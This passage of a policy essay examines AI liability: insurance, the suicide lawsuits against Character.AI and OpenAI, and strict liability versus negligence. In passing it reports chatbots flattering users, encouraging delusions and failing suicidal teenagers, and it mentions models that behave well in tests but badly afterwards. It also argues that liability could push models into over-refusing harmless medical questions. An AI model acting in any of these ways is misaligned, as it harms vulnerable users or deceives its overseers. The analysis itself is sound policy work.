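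The insurer could pay for the controls itself, but it may save more by paying for lawyers. Suppose it covers 100 companies and expects five breaches a year. Each breach costs $1 million to clean up and does $1.5 million of harm to customers, who recover an average of $400,000 through lawsuits. The insurer pays both the clean-up costs and the amount customers recover. Better security for all 100 companies would cost $2 million a year and prevent one breach, saving the insurer $1.4 million. Lawyers for the five breached companies would cost $250,000 and halve what customers recover, saving the insurer $1 million.

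| | Neither | Better security | Breach lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measure | 0 | $2.0m | $0.25m |
| Clean-up | $5.0m | $4.0m | $5.0m |
| Payments to customers | $2.0m | $1.6m | $1.0m |
| Total cost to the insurer | $7.0m | $7.6m | $6.25m |
| Measure, clean-up and harm to customers | $12.5m | $12.0m | $12.75m |

The insurer chooses the lawyers, which is the worst option for society. Lawyers are cheap partly because only customers that have had a breach need them, while the insurer has to protect all 100 customers to prevent one breach. The insurer also might lose the benefit of better security, since a customer can move to a competitor when its policy expires.

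Breach lawyers also do useful work, such as telling a company which customers it must notify. Insurers can also speed up a response by giving a small company immediate access to experts at a pre-agreed price. Woods and colleagues think this has probably improved planning for breaches, especially at companies that would otherwise have had no plan.

But the lawyers make it harder for the insurer to learn what would prevent the next attack. The insurer usually accepts a phone call instead of a report, because it would have to pay if the report helped plaintiffs win. It then can't tell whether the breached companies lacked a particular safeguard. Underwriters may badly want that information to set prices, while claims staff see little use for it. This may change, since Schwarcz and colleagues heard of one insurer that had drafted a policy requiring customers to hand over investigators' reports.

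### The debate over AI insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same failure with many kinds of AI. Insurers should be able to price the risk of self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count. They will have more trouble pricing the risk that a chatbot fails a suicidal user or an agent sends money to the wrong account, because companies often don't have to report such incidents.

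Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that AI insurers will know which precautions to require. Cyber insurers had a few familiar safeguards to choose from, but experts on AI safety agree on little beyond broad ideas such as testing and audits. Even good data can go out of date quickly. Cyber insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers could end up providing lawyers and demanding symbolic safeguards, which would reduce liability without making the systems safer. They would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents.

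Cristian Trout, who defends insurance, is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that provides AI insurance and would benefit if policymakers accepted his argument. He says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC didn't fund it. He has also promoted AI insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist. These ties are a reason to check how much his evidence can support, though they don't make it wrong.

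Trout replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that cyber insurers have begun to solve their information problem. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. They have also agreed on some controls that a company must have to get coverage, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

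A required control avoids the problem with revenue-based premiums, because a company that refuses it can't buy the policy at any price. The research that Woods and colleagues cite found that cyber insurance had done little for prevention, but it dates from 2023 or earlier and can't rule out recent improvement. To show that the new methods work, insurers would need evidence that the companies they scan suffer fewer attacks than similar companies they don't scan.

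AI insurers could do something comparable by attacking a model themselves before covering it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests they might require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions, such as text on a web page, hijack an AI agent. A tester can try thousands of such attacks cheaply. It is less clear what an insurer should require against a model that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards.

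Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. If the premium rises with the number of people using a model, a developer pays more as it exposes more people to the risk, even if the insurer can't judge its safeguards. This could slow a reckless launch, but it wouldn't give the developer any reason to retrain the model, since a safer model with the same number of users would cost just as much to insure.

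Trout's evidence on pricing comes partly from insurers' loss ratios, meaning claims as a share of premiums. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio for the year was only 32%. Trout attributes the later surge in claims largely to the pandemic and notes that loss ratios have since recovered. These figures show that insurers can charge enough to make a profit, but not that their customers became safer. Trout acknowledges that policies excluding the largest disasters also help keep claims low.

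Trout's best example of insurers improving safety is nuclear power. Insurers inspect each plant and base its premium partly on an engineering assessment. By the 1970s they had estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be much closer. Trout credits insurers with part of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents, but a federal regulator supervised the same plants, so it is hard to know how much the insurers contributed.

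Nuclear insurance is also an imperfect comparison for AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that nuclear insurance covers only about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator. Businesses use AI models in thousands of places. Trout's proposal is narrower than that objection suggests, because it would insure only a few leading developers, and only against catastrophes. Ideally, in his view, the developers would own the insurer jointly, which would give each a reason to watch the others. They would also want low premiums and lenient inspections, although no single company would control the board.

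Trout shares Schwarcz and Wolff's concern about the lawyers. He thinks regulation by insurance fails most severely when an insurer finds legal manoeuvring cheaper than reducing harm, and that governments have to fix this with rules that force companies to disclose incidents and leave less room to argue about fault. He disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff mainly about whether insurers would then do valuable safety work. The record of ordinary cyber insurance gives more support to Schwarcz and Wolff, but nuclear power suggests that insurers can do better when they face very large losses and have the right to inspect.

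### How insurers treat AI developers in late 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One exclusion proposed by W.R. Berkley would apply to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation might be enough to remove coverage. But insurers don't always use the exclusions they file, and AIG said it had no current plans to adopt the one it obtained.

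In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned insurance brokers that most of their clients hadn't checked for them.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, whereas developers can't get insurers to sell them enough cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in late 2025, far less than the billions at stake in lawsuits against it. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can pay, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurance also hadn't fully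 paid for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which didn't concern unsafe behaviour by its models.

An underinsured developer pays more of the cost of the harm it causes, up to the limit of what it can afford. That gives it more reason to prevent harm, but insurers have little reason to inspect its work. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurance companies that a business owns to cover its own risks. A captive can set money aside for future claims, but it is unlikely to deny its owner coverage over poor model testing.

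A few specialist insurers do offer cover for AI in return for information. CSIS reports that Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI tool for screening mortgage applications and insures the tool's performance. Beazley asks companies structured questions about how they govern AI, which could repeat the weaknesses of the cyber questionnaires. The largest of these policies pay $25 million to $50 million, which may matter to a small software company but is too little to influence how a leading lab trains its models.

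Developers also use contracts to pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. A clinic that paid $20,000 for a chatbot could recover at most that amount from OpenAI under the contract, even if the chatbot's mistake led to a $2 million claim by a patient. The patient isn't a party to the contract and may still be able to sue OpenAI directly. If the clinic's own insurance policy excludes AI, the clinic has a strong reason to demand a safer product. But a small clinic has little power to negotiate with a leading lab and may stop using the chatbot instead.

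## What AI companies changed after they were sued

Since October 2024, families have sued AI companies over deaths and mental breakdowns that they blame on chatbots. These suits are the first good chance to see how AI developers themselves respond to the risk of tort liability. Character.AI and OpenAI, the two main defendants, changed their products after families sued them. But journalists, regulators and legislators were pressing them at the same time, and OpenAI had begun some of its changes before any family sued it.

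### The lawsuits by late 2026

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, including cartoon figures and supposed therapists. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of these characters and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling treated the chatbot app as a product, at least for claims about its design.

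The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the case. The court dismissed the suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas on terms that weren't immediately available, ABC 17 News reported. Other developers therefore learned that a judge would let such a claim go forward, but not how much it would cost them.

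Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in the first suit of its kind against the company. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases over ChatGPT (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported that by 4 September the company faced more than 50 suits alleging psychological harm, injury or death. Thirty of these were new suits by survivors of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

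The claims have also become more varied. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a more recent case, in which parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her seizure medicine.

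State governments have sued too. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. This charge is closer to false advertising than to negligence.

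By early December 2026, no verdict or settlement had been reported in any of the suits over harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI has therefore been responding to the prospect of damages and to bad publicity, not to a judgment.

### Character.AI's changes

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced safety measures that included a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline, changes to the model for minors, a notice after an hour of use, and a new disclaimer reminding users that the chatbot wasn't a real person. These measures would have taken more than a day to build, so the company had either been working on them already or knew that a lawsuit or news story was coming.

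Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. Within days the company announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers, and in March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of how long their children used the app and which characters they talked to. The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia's suit, when the company said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Minors could still use other features, such as those for making videos and stories.

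Character.AI's separate model for teenagers was safety work if it behaved better, and its disclaimer was mostly documentation. Ending open-ended chats for teenagers restricted the service, which protects them only if the company can identify who is a teenager and they don't switch to a worse chatbot. Character.AI doesn't seem to have published any measurement of harm before and after these changes.

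In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general complained that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, that users could get around them, and that a future owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's work to reduce flattery started before the Raine suit. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they said. On 4 August it announced reminders to take breaks and said it was working on better ways to detect distress. Three days later it launched GPT-5, which it said flattered users less, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers.

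The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines, in their suit later that month, asked for mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. Within a day of the filing, OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of serious distress.

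OpenAI announced age prediction in mid-September and began rolling it out widely in January 2026. It also began sending some sensitive conversations to a slower model that reasons before it answers, and retrained ChatGPT to calm users and direct them to help. It made these last two changes instead of adopting the family's third demand in the form they wanted. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

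| Change | Announced | Shipped | Kind of change | Public evidence of less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: helpline pop-up and disclaimer | Oct 2024 | Late 2024 | Safety work; documentation | None known |
| Character.AI: separate model for minors | Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 | Safety work | None known |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chats for minors | Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 | Restriction | None known |
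| OpenAI: flattering update withdrawn | Apr 2025 | Apr 2025 | Safety work | None known |
| OpenAI: parental controls | Aug 2025 | Sept 2025 | Restriction; safety work (alerts) | None known |
| OpenAI: retraining on distress and delusions | Aug 2025 | Oct 2025 | Safety work | Better answers in OpenAI's own tests |
| OpenAI: age prediction | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | Restriction | None known |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o withdrawn | Jan 2026 | Feb 2026 | Restriction | Indirect, from tests of newer models |

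### How much safer did ChatGPT become?

OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT is the change with the best evidence behind it. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had consulted more than 170 clinicians and updated ChatGPT's main model. On difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of answers that met its standard rose from 77% with the August version of GPT-5 to 91%. On conversations involving psychosis or mania, it rose from 27% to 92%.

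Those are large gains, and the second suggests that the August model still handled delusions badly. But OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and graded the result. The clinicians it asked to judge answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests also don't measure what happens to people who read the chatbot's answers.

Outside testers have sometimes found worse results. Soon after GPT-5 launched, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent it 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and similar subjects. The group judged 53% of the answers harmful, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The test came before the October retraining, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's later figures, but it is a reason to have them checked independently.

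The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of whether the changes worked. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, then about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide however well the chatbot behaved, and their families might sue. Many of the suits filed in 2026 also concern conversations from before the changes.

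Parental controls help only families that use them. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, bypassed them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. The alerts are potentially more valuable because they give someone a chance to intervene when OpenAI's systems detect danger. The Raines allege that those systems had already flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued.

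Age prediction can protect teenagers whose parents do nothing, but it makes mistakes. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that ChatGPT's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would give them the adult version. If the teenage version is safer, this is still better than giving all minors the adult one.

Ending a conversation about suicide, as the Raines wanted, could also do harm by leaving a desperate person with nobody to talk to. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI used to tell ChatGPT to refuse such conversations, but five days before GPT-4o's launch told it not to "change or quit the conversation." Whether refusing or continuing is safer probably depends on what the chatbot says next, but a company afraid of being sued may prefer refusal because it is easier to defend.

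### The scorecard defence

OpenAI cited its published safety scorecard in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, which shows how a company uses its records in court. The company was producing scorecards well before the suit. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published in April 2025, describes one that rates a model's capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards. The lawsuit therefore can't explain why the company kept scorecards, though it does explain why its lawyers cited one.

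The scorecard is evidence only about the risks OpenAI tested. The one it published for GPT-4o in August 2024 covered cyberattacks, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy, but not users' mental health. OpenAI also publishes test results on requests about self-harm, and may have been referring to those in its answer.

The Raines challenge those results in their complaint. They allege that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single messages, but 73.5% when the company later used longer conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Adam talked to ChatGPT for months, so a perfect score on single messages may be accurate but still be a poor measure of the danger he faced.

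This example shows why a court has to ask what a test measured. Accepting the 100% figure would give OpenAI credit for a test that missed the problem. If a judge instead asks for results on long conversations, every developer has a reason to test those before release.

OpenAI's other defences in the teen suicide lawsuit also rely on records, such as its count of more than 100 times that ChatGPT referred the teenager to help. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's lawyers blamed the teenager's misuse of the product and cited terms of use that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* adds that the company invoked Section 230.

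A referral to a helpline can save a life, but it is also easy to add and count. If courts gave a lot of weight to the number of referrals, a developer could satisfy them by adding a helpline to every risky answer without fixing the rest of it. Clauses about misuse have even less effect on a teenager in distress, who has probably never read them.

Plaintiffs also use OpenAI's records. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation that the company compressed months of testing into a week. It also quotes OpenAI's public admission, after the failed April 2025 update, that GPT-4o had given answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous." The admission was part of an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong, which other developers could learn from. If that account helps prove that OpenAI knew about the danger, lawyers may advise against writing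 similar ones.

The state suits make safety claims even riskier. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of building a façade of safety, with examples including an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and an app rating that declared ChatGPT suitable for 12- or 13-year-olds. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing the company's web page on parental controls and responding, "Not so."

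A scorecard can therefore help OpenAI against a claim of negligence and hurt it against a claim of deception. This weakens the substitution argument, because defensive documentation is riskier if the company may have to pay damages for exaggerating. OpenAI could respond by making its safety claims true, or by making them so vague that nobody can disprove them.

### What companies tell investors and bankruptcy courts

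Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it couldn't find a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists potential liabilities from litigation alongside high costs.

The lawsuits may account for only part of Character.ai's financial trouble. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) stressed that the company was still losing money heavily after making its product worse for users. The limits on teenagers may also have driven customers away. Because the settlements are secret, outsiders cannot calculate how much of the trouble came from tort claims.

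Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what happens when a defendant becomes judgment-proof, or unable to pay everything it owes. People with new claims have to compete with other creditors for whatever is left, and the company has little reason to spend money on safety that will benefit only its next owner. The company planned to auction its platform on 1 December along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the plan. The only bidder the company had disclosed was formed a day before the company picked it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

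Garcia's suit may still influence companies that can pay damages. Google was a defendant because it had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, in a deal that eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* values at $2.7 billion. A large company that might share liability has a reason to examine a start-up's safety practices before making such a deal.

Companies selling shares to the public also describe their liability risks. Anthropic did so in the October 2026 warning about insurance, which Sellers reported. A year earlier, Meta told investors that trials over harm to young users of its social networks might lead to a material loss.

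These warnings show that executives and their lawyers take tort exposure seriously, but not that anyone spent more on safety as a result. Investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, so the warnings are partly defensive documentation. A filing would be more useful if it reported what the company had spent to reduce the risk it described.

### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

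The strongest evidence for deterrence is OpenAI's parental controls. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years without them. OpenAI promised them within a day of the Raine suit and delivered them five weeks later, and they matched one of the family's demands. The Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry into chatbots and children after the promise, on 11 September, and California passed its law on companion chatbots later still, so neither can have prompted the promise, although OpenAI may have anticipated them.

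Even in this case, OpenAI faced other pressure besides the suit. *The New York Times* published a long article about Adam's death on the day his parents sued. The day before, 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety. OpenAI might have acted on the article alone, although the suit gave the story much of its force by making public what ChatGPT had written.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the company will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation." This commitment is about future work and doesn't explain why OpenAI introduced the parental controls. A defendant would also be unlikely to admit that it made its product safer because of a lawsuit.

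The evidence that a lawsuit prompted the change is weaker for Character.AI's restriction on teenagers' chats. The company attributed the restriction to news reports and questions from regulators. It came a day after two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and about two weeks after California's governor signed that state's law on AI companions. Garcia's suit was a year old by then, so the company could have acted much sooner if the suit alone had been enough.

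But Garcia's suit had helped create those other pressures. According to the Illinois Attorney General, several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued. Garcia also campaigned for the California law. As with car recalls, a lawsuit can change what companies do by giving regulators and legislators the facts they need. This is an effect of tort law, although the threat of damages may have had little to do with it.

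Other changes had clearer causes outside the courts. Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the flattering update, and users' protests led it to bring GPT-4o back, which was probably a step away from safety. When OpenAI retired the model for good, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The many lawsuits over GPT-4o gave the company another reason to retire it, but so did the cost of maintaining an old model with few users.

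Staff had been pressing for more caution too. Dupré writes that months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI debated whether to warn the police about the shooter's conversations but only closed her account, and she opened another. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported this in February 2026, the Canadian government summoned the company's executives, and OpenAI promised to refer more such cases to the police. The victims' families hadn't yet sued, so press coverage and the government's anger were enough to produce the promise.

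Companies that weren't facing such suits made similar changes. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks Meta said it would train the chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers. Meta was still under some legal pressure, because it faced other suits over children's safety.

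By December 2025, Anthropic had done much the same retraining as OpenAI without facing a publicised suit over a user's suicide, which makes it a better comparison. That month, it described a system it had added to detect users at risk and show them where to find help. It also reported that its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower than an earlier one on tests of flattery and encouragement of delusions.

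xAI's experience points the same way. In January 2026 it restricted its Grok chatbot's ability to create sexualised images of real people, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the service and Britain's regulator had opened an investigation. The company is now fighting a proposed class action by women depicted in such images, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports, but the foreign governments had moved faster than any court could.

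None of these companies is a clean control. Anthropic's lawyers could also read the Raine complaint, and deterrence is meant to make companies act before they are sued. OpenAI's changes before August 2025 might likewise have been partly a response to Garcia's suit against Character.AI. If tort exposure rose for every developer at once, comparing those that were sued with those that weren't would understate its effect.

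The dates suggest that the lawsuits had a modest deterrent effect. They probably brought forward some protections for teenagers by months, and they may have added urgency to the October retraining, when OpenAI's test scores on delusions improved most. They are less likely to have prompted the work on flattery, which OpenAI had already begun and Anthropic also did. All of these changes concern harms that families can see and lawyers can describe to a jury. None of the families' suits were based on a model hiding its aims from its developers.

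The changes also went beyond documentation. OpenAI retrained its main model and gave up some revenue from teenagers and from fans of GPT-4o. Its internal messages could show whether the lawyers or the safety staff persuaded the company to make each change. Plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases can request those messages in discovery, although OpenAI may claim privilege over some of them.

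## How the liability rule changes the answer

Whether a company prefers a better record to a safer system depends partly on the liability rule. A company may win a negligence case with a file of test reports and sign-offs, but it can't defeat a strict liability claim that way. Strict liability loses some of this advantage if victims can't trace the harm to the company or the company can't afford the damages.

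### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is a leading advocate of strict liability for AI developers. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) treats risky AI much as economists treat pollution. The developer keeps the profits from releasing a model while strangers bear much of the risk, so the law should make the developer pay for the harm. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that courts should treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability.

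Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts ask narrow questions. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers whether they used well-established alignment techniques and safety tests, but not whether they should have released the model at all. Suppose OpenAI ran the usual tests before a launch, and a criminal then got around the safeguards and used the model for a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards would probably fail.

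Weil went further in a July 2026 paper, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes. Weil wrote that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent." In Weil's view, a negligence claim fails if no known precaution would have stopped the harm, because the court can't name one that the developer should have taken.

If Weil is right, a lab that has taken every established precaution needs only good proof that it did so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab's model still poses $30 million of expected harm to other people, and that a $5 million research project would probably cut this to $20 million. Under negligence, the project saves the lab nothing because it already meets the standard, but under strict liability it saves the lab $10 million in expected damages. This is why Weil says liability can encourage precautions that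 are "optimal rather than merely reasonable".

Weil also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, and it gives companies no checklist to follow. A developer has to make its systems safe enough that deploying them is worth the damages it expects to pay, whichever state the victim sues in.

### Can it be negligent to release a model at all?

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil misdescribes the law. Courts can find that a company was careless to sell a product at all, as Pennsylvania's highest court said of drugs too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a woman whom a cricket ball had hit outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there. (The club won, because the risk was so small.)

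Courts don't second-guess a driver who takes a longer route for the scenery, because society accepts the risks of ordinary driving. Ramakrishnan thinks society doesn't similarly accept a company releasing a dangerous AI system and then saying that nobody could have predicted what it would do. He doubts that a jury would accept this excuse from a developer whose model had stolen someone's property or urged a child to commit suicide.

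Ramakrishnan seems to be right that negligence can apply to these cases, but it is less clear how often it would. A jury would have to decide that a whole industry's way of releasing models was unreasonable, and most viable claims settle before a verdict. Weil's point about incentives also partly holds. If the jury thinks the release was reasonable, perhaps because the model helps millions of people, the developer owes nothing for harm from the remaining risk and gains nothing in court by reducing that risk further.

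Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because developers would have to pay for all the harm their models cause while other people received much of the benefit. For example, if a developer has to pay whenever someone harms themselves using its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine, it may train the model to refuse such questions far too often. These refusals would resemble doctors avoiding useful care for fear of liability (negative defensive medicine) rather than doing extra paperwork. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

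Weil proposes that governments reward AI's wider benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by refusing the question about medicine. To change that, the government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answers, which he thinks it is unlikely to do well or soon. Weil has a partial defence, because he expects strict liability to discourage a release only when the risks are high compared with the benefits. That defence is stronger the more customers will pay for the benefits, so it is weakest for free advice.

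A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the boundary. An AI system that can attack a power grid without human help would presumably count. It is harder to say whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, should count, and defenders need those skills too. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the application and the type of harm.

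Records would still matter under strict liability. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of bad conduct could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence about causation would matter even more, because the victim would have little else to prove. A company could therefore stop writing reports on how careful it had been but still avoid research that might connect its model to an injury.

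### When the company can't afford the damages

The worst harms from AI could make any developer judgment-proof, and Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability then gives weaker incentives than negligence. His example is a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can do nothing or choose one of three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected loss | Total cost to the company | Cost plus expected harm |
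|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100m | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability, the company loses its $5 billion if the catastrophe happens, but no more. The basic regime costs $10 million and cuts the company's expected loss by $50 million. The advanced regime would cost another $40 million and cut that loss by only another $25 million. The comprehensive regime would cost $150 million more than the advanced one and cut the loss by another $20 million. The company therefore buys only the basic regime.

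Society would gain most from the comprehensive regime. The basic regime prevents $2 billion of expected harm, moving to the advanced regime prevents another $1 billion, and moving from there to the comprehensive one prevents another $800 million. Each improvement is worth several times its cost, but most of the benefit would go to the potential victims.

A negligence rule can change the company's choice because it offers a way to keep the $5 billion. If a court would treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, a company that adopted it would spend $50 million and owe nothing after a catastrophe, which is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic regime. The advanced regime can be worth buying even if the company might still lose in court. If the company would certainly lose with the basic regime, the advanced one only has to reduce the chance of losing to below 40%.

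On Ramakrishnan's own numbers, negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, though he says it does so for both. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, and the company will never spend that to protect its assets when doing nothing costs it $100 million. A court that followed Hand's formula would still require the comprehensive regime, since the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of harm. The company would then go back to the basic regime, which costs it $60 million. In this example, a court would therefore get more safety by requiring only the advanced regime, even though Hand's formula calls for more.

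The benefit of a negligence rule also depends on whether the court can tell the advanced regime from the basic one. If the company could use a $5 million file to convince the court that its basic regime was the advanced one, it would spend $15 million in total and take no further precautions.

A larger company has more to lose, so with the same risks and costs, one with assets above $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability. Investors value the leading labs at more than that, but a lab's shares might be worth very little after a catastrophe, and Ramakrishnan also considers harms of a trillion dollars or more. He adds that a developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may gamble on a risky new model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

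This problem affects the most ambitious American proposal for strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. Developers would have to pay for a catastrophe even if they weren't at fault, and couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to customers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) defends this partly by arguing that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a lab.

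The bill would give developers no credit for good documentation, but it applies only to disasters, such as those that cause at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer is most likely to run out of money in these cases. Every frontier developer that helped build the model could owe the full amount, which increases the money available to victims. But the bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or minimum assets, so the company in Ramakrishnan's example would still be under the basic regime. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, and would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

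### Ball's case against expanding liability

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, objects to expanding tort liability under either rule. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that American innovation has flourished where the law limits lawsuits, as with COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile-phone towers and social media. Software companies have mostly protected themselves with contracts that disclaim responsibility, and Ball fears that judges and juries will gradually remove that protection, as they did for makers of physical goods.

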